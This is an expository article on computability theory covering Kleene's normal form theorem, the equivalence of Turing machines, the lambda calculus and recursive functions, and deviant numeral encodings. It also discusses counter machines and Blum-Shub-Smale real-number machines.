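"Mod" gives the remainder of a division and "div" gives the quotient without the remainder. Suppose the tape holds 10111 between blanks and the machine scans the third digit. Then L = 2 (binary 10), s = 1 and R = 3 (binary 11). After a move to the right, L′ = 5 (binary 101), s′ = 1 and R′ = 1. These values match the tape, where 101 now lies to the left of the scanned square and a single 1 lies to the right. A move to the left uses the same formulas with L and R exchanged, and writing a digit replaces s.

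A machine with k symbols needs base k instead of base 2. The machine that adds 1 to a binary number has three symbols, numbered 0 for the blank, 1 for the digit 0 and 2 for the digit 1. Each of its rules writes a symbol b before moving, so b replaces s in the formulas. A move to the left gives R′ = 3R + b, s′ = L mod 3 and L′ = L div 3. The computation on the input 11, which is three in binary, runs as follows.

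| Steps taken | Tape | State | L | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | seek | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | seek | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | seek | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | carry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | carry | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 00 | carry | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | halt | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The number 14 is 112 in base 3. Its digits, starting from the one nearest the scanned square, are 2, 1 and 1, which stand for the symbols 1, 0 and 0. The tape therefore holds 100, which is four in binary.

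### One search for the halting time

A machine's configuration consists of its state, numbered q, the scanned symbol s, and the numbers L and R, which encode the tape to the left and right of s. A single number, such as 2^q · 3^L · 5^s · 7^R, can encode all four, and repeated division recovers them. Because the machine's table has finitely many rules, a single function, "step", can take the code of each configuration to the code of the next. It checks which rule applies to q and s, then carries out the arithmetic for that rule. This function is primitive recursive.

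Let c(x, t) be the code of the configuration after t steps on input x. Then

c(x, 0) = start(x)

c(x, t + 1) = step(c(x, t))

where start(x) is the code of the configuration with x written on the tape. If the two-symbol machine receives x as a row of x ones to the right of the scanned square, for example, the start has L = 0, s = 0 and R = 2ˣ − 1. The two equations are a primitive recursion, so c is primitive recursive too. It has a value for every t, even if the machine never halts. (If the machine does halt, "step" leaves the configuration unchanged from then on.)

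A single unbounded search finds the number of steps to run by trying t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until c(x, t) contains the halting state. Another primitive recursive function then reads the result off the tape. If the machine never halts, the search never ends and the function has no value, as required. Every partial function that a Turing machine computes is therefore partial recursive.

Kleene's normal form theorem puts this into one formula. In the version given in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016), there are a primitive recursive test T and a primitive recursive function U such that every partial recursive function f has a number e with

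f(x) = U(μh: T(e, x, h)).

The number e describes a program, T checks whether h codes a complete halting computation of that program on x, and U extracts the result from h. Since h can list the computation's successive configurations, T only has to check that the first is correct, each later one follows from the one before, and the last is halting. Kleene's own proof used derivations from equations instead of machine configurations, as *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) recounts, but T and U had the same roles.

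T and U are the same for every program, so the formula is a universal machine written as an equation. If a primitive recursive function limited the number of steps, the search would be unnecessary and f would be primitive recursive. Ackermann's function is not primitive recursive, so no primitive recursive function limits the number of steps a Turing machine takes to compute it.

The theorem also extends to computations with an oracle. In the version in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), T takes a finite stretch of the oracle's answers as an additional input. This is enough because a computation that halts queries the oracle only finitely many times.

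The proof depends little on tapes and works for any model whose configurations can be numbered so that each step becomes a recursive function. Seiller notes that it applies to the lambda calculus, since terms can be coded as numbers and a reduction is then a partial recursive function of the code. For Turing machines, the step is so simple that *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) gives a single arithmetic expression for the successive configurations.

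### The other two links

To simulate the lambda calculus, a Turing machine keeps the current term on its tape as a string of symbols. It searches for the leftmost part of the form (λx.M) N, matching brackets to find where M and N end. Where a variable would clash with another of the same name, it renames one of them. It then copies N symbol by symbol into each place where x occurs in M, shifting the rest of the string to make room, and searches again. When nothing is left to reduce, it checks whether the term is a numeral and, if so, counts the repeated function applications in it. Always reducing the leftmost part first ensures that the machine finds the normal form if there is one.

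The third link, from recursive functions to lambda terms, is shown by programming each way of building recursive functions as a lambda term. If F and G are terms for f and g, then λx.F (G x) is a term for their composition. Primitive recursion needs a trick like the one Kleene used to subtract 1. To compute h(x, y), the term starts from the pair (0, f(x)) and replaces the current pair (i, v) with (i + 1, g(x, i, v)) y times. The second member of the last pair is the answer. For the product 3 · 2, the pairs are (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the answer is 6. Unbounded search uses a term that reproduces itself, like the one in the search for a square of at least 10.

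A correct translation of partial functions into the modified calculus has to force the evaluation of arguments. For example, let g be a search that never ends and let f be the function that is always 0. The recursive function f(g(x)) has no value, because composition requires the value of g(x) first. In the modified calculus, however, the term for f can discard its argument and return 0. Church's original calculus avoids this problem because its functions cannot discard their arguments. The variant that Forster uses also avoids it, because it evaluates every argument before passing it to a function.

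### Proofs checked by computer

Most textbooks prove equivalence with descriptions like those in the last few paragraphs, which leave out hundreds of details, such as what exactly is on the tape after each round of copying. Forster's dissertation supplies these details for nine models in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Forster knew of no earlier complete and uniform proof for all nine. The models form a circle in which each model in the following table simulates the one above it, and the first simulates the last.

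| Model | What counts as a step |
|---|---|
| Lambda calculus with arguments evaluated first | substitute an evaluated argument into a function |
| Turing machines with many tapes, with one tape, and with one tape and two symbols | read, write and move |
| Machines with stacks of binary digits | put a digit on a stack, or remove one and branch on it |
| Counter machines | add 1 to a counter, or subtract 1 and branch if it is already 0 |
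| FRACTRAN | multiply by a fraction |
| Diophantine equations | no steps; the result is part of a whole-number solution of a polynomial equation |
| Recursive functions | apply one of the defining equations or try the next number in a search |

Counters can simulate stacks using the same kind of arithmetic as for L and R. A stack of binary digits can be treated as a number, and pushing a digit onto the stack doubles the number and adds the digit. A counter machine can double a number by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the counter that holds it and adding 1 twice to another counter, which starts at 0, until the first counter reaches 0.

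FRACTRAN, a model invented by the mathematician John Conway, has an even shorter list of operations. A program is a list of fractions. At each step, the program multiplies the current number by the first fraction in the list that gives a whole number, and it stops when none does. The program with the single fraction 3/2 adds two numbers. To add 3 and 2, it starts with 2³ · 3² = 72 and produces 108, 162 and 243. It stops there because 243 is odd, and since 243 = 3⁵, the exponent 5 is the sum. To simulate a counter machine, a FRACTRAN program stores each counter as the exponent of a different prime.

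The simulations take up 52,000 lines of Coq, written by several people. Forster found the translation from the lambda calculus to Turing machines the most intricate, because terms are nested and contain variables while a tape is flat. The proof reduces this difference with an intermediate machine that stores each argument once and looks it up when needed, instead of copying it into terms. Forster also reports that the parts textbooks treat as routine often took the most work. The *Coq Library of Undecidability Proofs*, which includes this work, now contains a single file proving that most of its models compute the same relations on natural numbers.

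Work in other proof assistants covers fewer models. In 2013 Xu, Zhang and Urban linked three models in a cycle in Isabelle. They translated recursive functions into counter machines and counter machines into Turing machines, and verified a universal recursive function that simulates any Turing machine from its code. A survey in *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) finds formal definitions of Turing machines in five systems. Defining two models in the same system does not by itself connect them. *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* (Ciobâcă, Gratie and Rotariu, 2026) defines both Turing machines and the lambda calculus and proves the Church-Rosser theorem, but its results concern each model separately. *Monodromy Computation Model* (2026) introduces a new model and proves in Lean that it has a finite program for every partial recursive function.

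A computer check can correct published results. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) recomputed a set of published test runs with machines defined in Lean, and found that one run reported as 1,073 steps takes 1,173. The paper notes that readers must still trust that the formal definitions express the intended ideas. Equivalence proofs require little such trust, since the definitions are short and anyone can compare them with the originals. The Church-Turing thesis requires more, because there is no formal definition of an effective method to compare with the others.

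### Convergence as evidence

Church used equivalence as an argument for the thesis as early as 1936. That two "widely different" and "equally natural" definitions had turned out to be equivalent strengthened the case that they were as general as the intuitive notion allows. When Church reviewed Turing's paper the following year there were three definitions. Church's *Review of On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* remarks that recursiveness and lambda-definability are easier than Turing machines to build into a system of symbolic logic, so the equivalence also lets logicians use whichever definition suits the task. By 1952 Kleene could add several more, including two systems of Post's for rewriting strings, and others have followed since. Gandy called this the "argument by confluence". (It has nothing to do with the confluence of reductions in the lambda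 calculus.)

Kleene also argued from experience. Every effectively calculable function that anyone had investigated turned out to be Turing-computable, and every known way of making new calculable functions from old ones had a counterpart for making new Turing machines from old ones. The second observation is stronger because it covers families of functions that nobody has examined individually.

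Gödel was impressed that Turing's work had given an absolute definition of an epistemological notion, one "not depending on the formalism chosen", as he put it in 1946. Provability does depend on the formalism. A sentence that one formal system cannot prove may be provable in a stronger system, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic leaves some sentences that only a stronger system can prove. But stronger systems do not allow people to calculate more functions. Suppose a very strong system proves the equation f(n) = m exactly when it is true. A Turing machine can generate the system's proofs one after another until it finds one that gives the value of f(n), so f was already Turing-computable.

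Critics reply that agreement among definitions does not make any of them right. The logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Elliott Mendelson, who defended the thesis, conceded that all the definitions might capture a notion related to effective computability but not identical to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dershowitz and Gurevich call the argument from equivalence "weak" and point out that physicists found Newtonian mechanics lacking only after it had lasted far longer than the thesis has so far.

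Smaller classes of functions show that Kreisel's worry is reasonable. Finite automata that read in one direction, those that read in both, and the search patterns called regular expressions all pick out the same sets of strings, yet none of them can check whether a string has as many a's as b's. The primitive recursive functions also have several equivalent definitions, all of which leave out Ackermann's function. They can be defined as the functions computed by programs whose loops all have limits fixed in advance, or as those computed by Turing machines that halt within a primitive recursive number of steps.

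The proof of the middle link explains a good part of the convergence. Any model with numbered configurations and recursive steps computes only recursive functions, however different it looks. The only surprise is that so many short lists of operations are enough to compute all of them. Convergence is therefore good evidence against an accident of notation, such as a calculable function that lambda terms happen to miss, but poor evidence against an error that all the models share. The most important assumption they share is that each step is simple enough for a recursive function to reproduce, and Turing's analysis of the human calculator supports it directly. Gandy thought that evidence from known cases could not settle the question, since some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". Turing's analysis implies that such a calculation would need a step that does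 not break down into bounded observations and changes.

### Interactive computation

All the classical models receive their whole input at the start, give an output and stop. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin believe this is a shared error. An operating system runs indefinitely, and its later inputs may depend on its earlier outputs, as when a user reads a message and decides what to type. Wegner and Goldin conclude that Turing machines do not capture all of computation and that the Church-Turing thesis, in the broad form many people quote, is a myth.

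The usual reply is that each round of an interaction computes a function. From the stored data d and the new input i, the system calculates an output o and new stored data d′:

r(d, i) = (o, d′).

For example, a cash machine might serve an account that holds 100. The input "withdraw 30" produces the output "pay 30" and the new balance 70. The input "withdraw 80" then produces a refusal and leaves the balance at 70. If a person could work out each round by an effective method, then by the thesis a Turing machine can compute r. The machine writes the output o and the new balance d′ on its tape and halts until somebody supplies the next input. Gurevich counts the simulation of interactive algorithms by Turing machines as further confirmation of the thesis, as far as inputs and outputs are concerned.

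Over an unlimited time, the machine may still produce a sequence of outputs that no Turing machine could produce alone, because the user's choices need not follow any computable rule. But a clerk with paper and pencil who received the same inputs would produce the same outputs, so the machine has no advantage over the person. In his 1936 paper, Turing mentions "choice machines", which stop at certain points and wait for an external operator to make a choice, but he sets them aside because he does not need them there.

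In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson parodies the objection by imagining that he spends a decade arguing that the thesis fails because Turing machines cannot toast bread, and proposes a new model with toasting as a primitive operation. Nobody ever claimed that a Turing machine could toast bread without a toaster attached, and it likewise needs communication devices to communicate. The parody is a fair defence of the thesis, which concerns functions that a person can calculate, but it is less fair to the study of interaction. Vijay D'Silva, commenting on the post, agreed that Turing machines can simulate every interactive formalism, but added that the encodings obscure the questions that interaction researchers want to ask. Aaronson accepted that Turing machines do not capture every aspect of computation satisfactorily.

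In another comment on the post, Neel Krishnaswami describes an operation that a Turing machine can perform and a lambda term cannot. The operation receives two computations, either of which may run forever, and must answer "true" if at least one of them returns "true". A Turing machine that receives descriptions of the two computations can alternate between them, running one step of each at a time, and answer as soon as either returns "true". A lambda term that receives them as terms can only use them, not inspect them, and if it starts with one that never ends, it never gets to the other. Krishnaswami adds that for functions that take other functions as arguments, there are about half a dozen notions of computability, none of which includes another.

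This is consistent with the equivalence theorems, which are about functions on natural numbers. If the lambda term receives the two computations as numerals that describe them, it can alternate between steps of the two, as the machine does. The difference comes only from how the arguments are presented.

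## Can the way numbers are written add computing power?

Turing machines work on strings of symbols, so a machine computes a function on numbers only under an encoding that fixes which string stands for which number. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, gives the example of a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for n, it computes 2n. If n + 1 strokes stand for n, so that even 0 has a visible numeral, the same machine computes 2n + 1. If only the inputs have the extra stroke, it computes 2n + 2. Textbooks use all three conventions. Choosing among them does not change which functions Turing machines can compute, because a machine can always add or remove a stroke, but some other encodings do change this.

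### Halting as a parity check

We can number the programs that run without input in some ordinary way, such as by length and then alphabetically. No Turing machine can tell from these numbers, for every program, whether it halts. We can then give the programs new numerals, with even numerals going in order to those that halt and odd numerals to those that run forever. The following table does this for an imaginary list on which programs 0, 3 and 4 halt.

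| Ordinary number | Does the program halt? | New numeral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 2 |
| 4 | yes | 4 |
| 5 | no | 5 |

A machine given the new numeral can tell whether the program halts by checking whether the last digit is even. Boker and Dershowitz (2008) use a similar example in *The Church-Turing Thesis over Arbitrary Domains* to conclude that a single function on an arbitrary set of objects is neither computable nor uncomputable until someone chooses an encoding.

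The example does not refute Turing's theorem, because no effective method could assign the new numerals. Casanova and Santini (2017), in *On the relation between representations and computability*, make the trick more obvious. They write each machine and its input in the usual way and add one symbol, which is 1 if the machine halts on that input and 0 if it does not. The encoding of outputs can also hide the answer. If we read an output as "yes" when it describes a program that halts, and as "no" otherwise, a machine that leaves its input unchanged solves the halting problem. Philosophers now call such schemes deviant encodings, and Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings*, describe several techniques that work through the input or the output.

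Rescorla points out that re-encoding can make any function with only finitely many values computable, but it cannot do this for every function. Boker and Dershowitz mention a function that moves the numbers around in cycles. If the programs are numbered from 1, the function has one cycle for each program that runs forever, and the length of the cycle is the program's number. A new encoding changes the names of a cycle's members but not its length. If a machine could compute this function under an encoding that uses every numeral, one could follow the numerals around their cycles to list all the programs that run forever. One can also list all the programs that halt by running every program a few steps at a time. Each program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, which would decide the halting problem.

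The parity trick also fails for programs that take inputs, as long as the machine receives the program's numeral and the input separately. The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable still works, because it requires every program to have a numeral but not an effective method for assigning them. In that proof, a program copies its input p and tests whether program p halts on p. Casanova and Santini's extra symbol blocks this step because the symbol depends on both the program and the input, and the copying program cannot write the right symbol for the pair (p, p).

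The encoding of pairs can also take computing power away. In another of Casanova and Santini's examples, two binary numbers lie on either side of the scanned square, with their last digits next to it, and 0 also serves as the blank. No machine can determine whether the two numbers are equal. If it outputs "equal" for n and n after s steps, it has read at most s squares on each side, so it gives the same output when one of the numbers has a different digit further out. Marking the ends of the numbers makes the comparison possible.

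### Losing the successor function

Some simple functions become uncomputable under the parity encoding. In the table, the function that adds 1 to a program's ordinary number takes the new numeral 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 5. The course notes *Nowhere to Hide* include an exercise to prove or disprove that no machine can compute this function for the full list.

This encoding makes halting computable only by making the successor function uncomputable. If a machine could compute successors in this encoding, we could start with the numeral for program 0 and apply the machine n times to reach the numeral for program n. The last digit would then show whether program n halts. That would solve the halting problem in the ordinary numbering, which is impossible.

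### How a model can be stronger than itself

Computer scientists compare models in two standard ways. The first is containment, by which the recursive functions are stronger than the primitive recursive functions because they include all of them and Ackermann's function too. Containment doesn't apply when two models work on different objects, such as lambda terms and tapes. The second way is to count one model as at least as strong as another if it can simulate the other under some encoding.

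One model can compute only some of another's functions and still compute all of them when numbers are written differently. Boker and Dershowitz's *How to Compare the Power of Computational Models* describes a model that computes, for each recursive function f, the function that takes 2n to 2f(n) and leaves odd numbers unchanged. These functions are all recursive, but the model can't compute every recursive function, since it can't add 1 to an odd number. If we write every number n as 2n, however, the model computes every recursive function. To add 1 to 3, for example, it turns 6 into 8, which stands for 4.

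So the model can simulate the recursive functions, which strictly contain it. A common way to prove that B is stronger than A is to show that B can simulate something that strictly contains A, but by this method the model would be stronger than itself.

One might blame the unused odd numerals and insist that every numeral stand for some number. But this doesn't help. Consider a very weak model that computes only the constant functions "always 1", "always 3", "always 5" and so on. Now change what the numerals mean:

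| Numeral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New meaning | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

If the pattern continues, every number still has exactly one numeral. The model's outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on now mean 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the model has gained the function "always 0" without losing any others. In *The Influence of Domain Interpretations on Computational Models*, Boker and Dershowitz give an example of the same effect in a model that includes the successor function and can feed the result of any of its functions into any other.

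They also work out which rearrangements of the numerals never make any model stronger or weaker. These are the ones that return every number to its original place when repeated some fixed number of times. One example swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on. Another leaves 0 alone and swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and so on. But doing the first swap and then the second produces the rearrangement in the table above, which makes a model stronger. So a rule that allowed all harmless rearrangements would have to forbid applying one after another.

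Boker and Dershowitz instead redefine "stronger" so that B is strictly stronger than A if B can simulate A under some encoding and A cannot simulate B under any. The model on even numbers is then exactly as strong as the recursive functions. The recursive functions are still strictly stronger than the primitive recursive ones because, as Boker and Dershowitz proved, no encoding lets the primitive recursive functions simulate all the recursive ones.

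### Machines with two counters

The conflict also affects the two-counter machine, a standard model that can add 1 to either of its counters, subtract 1, and jump to another instruction if a counter is not zero. *Real time counter machines* credits Marvin Minsky with first showing, in 1961, that such a machine can simulate a Turing machine.

*Minsky the Theorist* (2016) outlines the method, which stores three numbers a, b and c in one counter as 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ and uses the other counter for working. If a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, the first counter holds 18. To add 1 to b, the machine multiplies 18 by 3, the same way a counter machine doubles a number, and the second counter then holds 54. To subtract 1 from b instead, it divides 18 by 3 by adding 1 to the second counter for every 3 it takes from the first, which gives 6. To test whether b is 0, it counts off the stored number in threes, and b is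 0 if anything is left over.

A machine with three counters can compute every recursive function of one argument without a special encoding. A two-counter machine can imitate it by storing the three counts a, b and c in one counter as the number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ. The number 2ⁿ represents a = n, b = 0 and c = 0, so a two-counter machine that starts with 2ⁿ can turn it into 2 to the power f(n) for any recursive function f.

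A two-counter machine can compute much less if it starts with n itself than if it starts with 2ⁿ. *HAKMEM* (Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel, 1972), a collection of short notes from MIT, records that Schroeppel proved on 26 September 1970 that no two-counter machine can turn n into 2ⁿ. Janis Barzdins and Frances Yao proved this independently. But a two-counter machine can turn 2ⁿ into 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is the same function with each number x written as 2ˣ.

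The obvious programs for computing 2ⁿ by repeated doubling fail. Such a program must keep track of both the current power of 2 and the number of doublings left. It could store both as exponents in one counter, but it would first have to turn n into an exponent, which is the same kind of task as computing 2ⁿ. Schroeppel's proof shows that all other programs fail too.

Machines with two counters are therefore weaker than machines with three when compared by containment, but equally strong when compared by simulation. Anyone can work out 2ⁿ with paper and pencil, so the encoding that writes n as 2ⁿ is not deviant in the way the parity encoding is. The two comparisons still conflict even if we allow only effective encodings, because such an encoding can perform a computation that a weak model cannot.

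### Why re-encoding cannot strengthen Turing machines

Boker and Dershowitz call a model complete if no encoding lets it compute all its original functions and at least one more. They proved that Turing machines and the recursive functions are complete. Two-counter machines are incomplete, and so is the lambda calculus if we count its functions on all terms, not just on numerals.

The proof depends on the successor function. Suppose that an encoding ρ writes each number n as the string ρ(n), and that under ρ Turing machines compute every recursive function and also some function g. The successor function is recursive, so some machine turns ρ(n) into ρ(n + 1) for every n. A Turing machine can then calculate g(n) in ordinary notation as follows:

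1. It starts with ρ(0) and applies the successor machine n times, which gives ρ(n).
2. It runs the machine that computes g under ρ, and obtains a string w.
3. It works out ρ(0), ρ(1), ρ(2) and so on until it finds w. The number it has reached is g(n).

So g was a recursive function all along. If g has no value at n, this calculation never ends, as it should.

The theorem assumes that different numbers have different strings, and that the same encoding applies to every function and to both inputs and outputs. The machine that solves the halting problem by doing nothing violates the second assumption, because we read its outputs differently from its inputs. The theorem also assumes that all the original functions remain computable, which the parity encoding violates because the successor function is no longer computable under it. The theorem doesn't need to assume that an effective method can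 carry out the encoding, because this follows from the successor function remaining computable.

The theorem does not apply to two-counter machines because they cannot translate n into 2ⁿ. If we used them as the standard of computability, a model could compute strictly more functions than the standard without being any stronger. Turing machines do not have this problem, so Boker and Dershowitz can state the Church-Turing thesis for whole models and allow any encoding that gives different objects different codes. In their version, every effective model is at most as strong as Turing machines.

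Completeness does not make comparisons reliable between models that only answer "yes" or "no" about strings. If infinitely many strings are in a set and infinitely many are not, we can rename its members as the strings of even length and all other strings as those of odd length. A finite automaton can then recognise the set. *Regularity Preserving but not Reflecting Encodings* (2015) discusses what such encodings mean for Boker and Dershowitz's comparison. A single renaming can do this for every set that a Turing machine can decide, which would make finite automata as strong as Turing machines. Renaming the strings does not change the answers "yes" and "no", so a function like the successor need not remain computable. A consistent policy is to compare these models by containment, without re-encoding their inputs, and to compare models that compute functions by simulation.

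### Acceptable notations

Another question is which encodings of numbers are legitimate. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro proposed in 1982 that a person who calculates in a notation should be able to write any number in it and to tell which number any numeral denotes. Shapiro admitted that these conditions were vague, and replaced them with the requirement that the successor function be computable in the notation. Bazhenov and Kalociński (2022), in *Relatively Acceptable Notation*, explain that a notation meets this requirement exactly when all recursive functions are computable in it. By the completeness proof, no other functions are then computable in it.

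A notation can have a computable order, meaning that an algorithm can tell which of two numerals denotes the larger number, without having a computable successor function. Bazhenov and Kalociński point this out, correcting an earlier suggestion by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf.

A simple counterexample uses two kinds of numeral. There is a numeral p for every program, and a further numeral p;s if program p halts after exactly s steps. Anyone can check whether p;s is a numeral by running program p for s steps. The numerals are ordered by p, and p comes just before p;s. If program 0 halts after 4 steps, program 1 runs forever and program 2 halts after 7 steps, the list begins

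0, 0;4, 1, 2, 2;7, 3

and these numerals denote the numbers from 0 to 5. Comparing two numerals is easy. But the numeral after p is p;s if program p halts and p + 1 if it does not, so a machine that always found the next numeral would solve the halting problem. One can compare numbers in this notation but not count in it.

### Is the requirement circular?

Rescorla accepts the Church-Turing thesis but finds a gap in Turing's argument for it. A person who looks at the last digit of a parity numeral obeys all of Turing's restrictions on symbols, squares and states of mind. Turing's analysis therefore covers functions on strings, but it doesn't restrict which numbers the strings stand for. Rescorla fills the gap by requiring a mechanical procedure for finding the number that any given numeral denotes.

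This rules out the parity encoding and completes the argument for the thesis. But Rescorla thinks it makes Turing's account circular as an analysis of what "computable" means, because it explains computing one number from another in terms of computing a number from a numeral. Choosing one fixed notation, such as strokes, would avoid the circularity, but the account would then describe only calculations in that notation, and people have also calculated in Roman numerals and Babylonian base 60.

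Shapiro's requirement seems to avoid both problems. It applies to any notation and requires only that a machine be able to turn each numeral into the next, which is a function on strings. Rescorla replies that this is not what makes a notation usable, and gives an example in which a number can have several numerals, as 7 does if we also allow 007. Let Y be an undecidable set of numbers that includes 0, and let y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on be its members in increasing order. In a slightly simplified version of Rescorla's example, the numeral (i, j) denotes yᵢ + j. A machine can add 1 by turning (i, j) into (i, j + 1), and any number n can be written as (0, n) because y₀ = 0. But no effective method can tell in general which number (i, 0) denotes, because such a method would decide Y.

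Rescorla concludes that being able to read a notation is more fundamental than being able to count in it. But if each number has only one numeral, the two requirements allow the same notations. The dispute is therefore about what "computable" means, and both sides agree on which functions are computable.

Several replies try to remove the circularity. Copeland and Proudfoot defended Turing's analysis against the charge in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010), and Rescorla answered them in 2012. Casanova and Santini consider it meaningless to call an encoding computable or uncomputable, because computability is defined only for what is already on the tape. They would instead require that a machine can list the encoded objects one after another, which for numbers again means computing the successor function. *The dependence of computability on numerical notations*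 (2021) argues that a notation is acceptable if we can use it for what we usually do with the objects, which is counting for numbers and drawing inferences for logical formulas. The paper accepts that this makes computability relative to our interests and abilities.

Boker and Dershowitz give a more direct answer. They argue that a function on the natural numbers is not well defined without the numbers' order, and that the successor function gives the numbers their meaning. On this view, a notation without a computable successor function encodes a set of unrelated objects, so requiring one only ensures that the objects are numbers. This is enough to defend the thesis against the charge of circularity, because Rescorla concedes that Turing's analysis covers functions on strings. It does not show that people have this requirement in mind when they call a function computable.

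Deviant encodings do not undermine the negative answer to Hilbert's question. A formula is already a string of symbols, so no one needs to choose an encoding before asking whether it is provable. One could give provable formulas even numerals and all others odd ones, but then no machine could carry out basic operations on formulas, such as finding the numeral for A → B from the numerals for A and B. *Nowhere to Hide* extends the completeness argument to any set of objects that can be built step by step, as formulas are. The argument does not extend to the set of all real numbers, because there are more real numbers than finite strings.

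## What changes if exact arithmetic on real numbers is elementary?

There are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so no notation can give every real number its own finite numeral. A machine that works on real numbers in general therefore needs another way to access them. One approach lets the machine store the numbers themselves and counts exact arithmetic on them as elementary. Another keeps Turing's elementary operations and supplies each number as an endless sequence of approximations. The two approaches make different classes of functions computable.

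### The Blum-Shub-Smale machine

Blum, Shub and Smale (1989), in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers*, chose the first solution. Each register of their machine holds one real number, with infinitely many digits. A program is a finite graph, much like Seiller's, and may contain finitely many real constants. At some nodes the machine adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides numbers in its registers. At others it tests whether a number is less than 0 and follows one of two arrows depending on the result. Every operation and test takes one step. The machine can also test whether x and y are equal, by checking that neither x − y nor y − x is less than 0.

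The model suits the way numerical analysts think about their algorithms. Newton's method for finding √2, for example, repeatedly replaces a guess x with x/2 + 1/x. Starting from 1, this gives 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408, the last of which agrees with √2 to five decimal places. An analyst counts a few arithmetic operations per round, but a Turing machine has to work through every digit, and the fractions roughly double in length each time. Ordinary computers round numbers to a fixed length, so a multiplication takes about the same time whatever the numbers are. Blum, Shub and Smale wanted a theory that shared this feature and could use the tools of geometry and analysis. Blum, in *Computing over the Reals* (2004), calls the classical theory's dependence on 0s and 1s "fundamentally inadequate" as a foundation for scientific computation.

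### A set that the machine cannot decide

The best-known result about the model concerns the Mandelbrot set. A complex number c belongs to this set if the sequence that starts at 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c stays within some bound. For c = −1 the sequence is 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, so −1 belongs to the set. For c = 1 it starts 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keeps growing, so 1 does not. A complex number is a pair of real numbers, so the machine can calculate the sequence exactly. Once a term is more than 2 away from 0, the sequence grows without limit. A program that halts when it reaches such a term therefore halts exactly on the numbers outside the set. Deciding the set would also require a program that halts exactly on the numbers inside it.

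No program halts exactly on the Mandelbrot set. A computation that halts follows a finite path through the program's graph, and all such paths can be listed. Along any one path, each register holds a fixed ratio of polynomials in the inputs, and each test imposes a polynomial inequality. The points c that follow a given path to its end therefore form a region whose edge consists of finitely many points and pieces of smooth curve. If a program halted exactly on the Mandelbrot set, the set would be a union of these regions, one for each path, and every point of its boundary would lie on the edge of one of them. The boundary would then have dimension at most 1. But Mitsuhiro Shishikura proved that the boundary is so jagged that its dimension is 2.

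The 1989 paper proved a similar result for most Julia sets, a related family of fractals. *Hypercomputing the Mandelbrot Set?* credits Blum and Smale with the theorem about the Mandelbrot set, and also reports Vasco Brattka's objection that the machine cannot decide even a simple region, the one above the curve y = eˣ. The machine fails there because no polynomial equation describes any stretch of the curve. Braverman and Cook (2006), in an article also called *Computing over the Reals*, add the curve itself and the Koch snowflake, both of which computers draw easily. Undecidability in this model is therefore weak evidence that a set is hard to compute in practice.

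### A constant that stores the halting problem

A program's constants may be any real numbers, including ones that encode answers no Turing machine can compute. If the programs that run without input are numbered from 0, one such constant is the number s between 0 and 1 whose binary digits record which of them halt. If programs 0, 3 and 4 halt and programs 1, 2 and 5 run forever, then s begins 0.100110.

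To read a digit, the machine doubles the number, which moves every digit one place to the left, and compares the result with 1. If the result is at least 1, the digit is 1, and the machine subtracts 1 before continuing. Otherwise the digit is 0.

| Program | Before doubling | After doubling | At least 1? | Does the program halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100110… | 1.00110… | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.00110… | 0.0110… | no | no |
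| 2 | 0.0110… | 0.110… | no | no |
| 3 | 0.110… | 1.10… | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.10… | 1.0… | yes | yes |

After n + 1 doublings, the machine determines whether program n halts, which no Turing machine can do for every n. Blum and colleagues describe this construction for an arbitrary set of whole numbers and compare the constant to an oracle. Since the digits can record any set, for any function on the natural numbers there is a machine of this kind that computes it. The program's graph is finite, but the constant in it contains an infinite amount of information, so it has the same effect as an infinite table of answers. The machine is not a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, because nobody could include s in a finite list of instructions. Whether a physical object could hold such a number exactly is a question about nature.

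A machine with exact real arithmetic can compute no more than a Turing machine if its constants are rational and its inputs are whole numbers. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing fractions gives another fraction, which a Turing machine can store as a pair of whole numbers. The Turing machine can also compare a/b with c/d, where b and d are positive, by comparing ad with bc, so it can simulate every step.

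A constant such as π adds no computing power either. Every register then holds a ratio of two polynomials in π with whole-number coefficients. No such polynomial has π as a root unless all its coefficients are 0, so two of these ratios are equal only if ordinary algebra turns one into the other, which a Turing machine can check. If they are not equal, the machine can calculate both to more and more digits until it finds which is larger. On whole numbers, the extra power therefore comes from constants that no Turing machine can compute, not from exact comparison.

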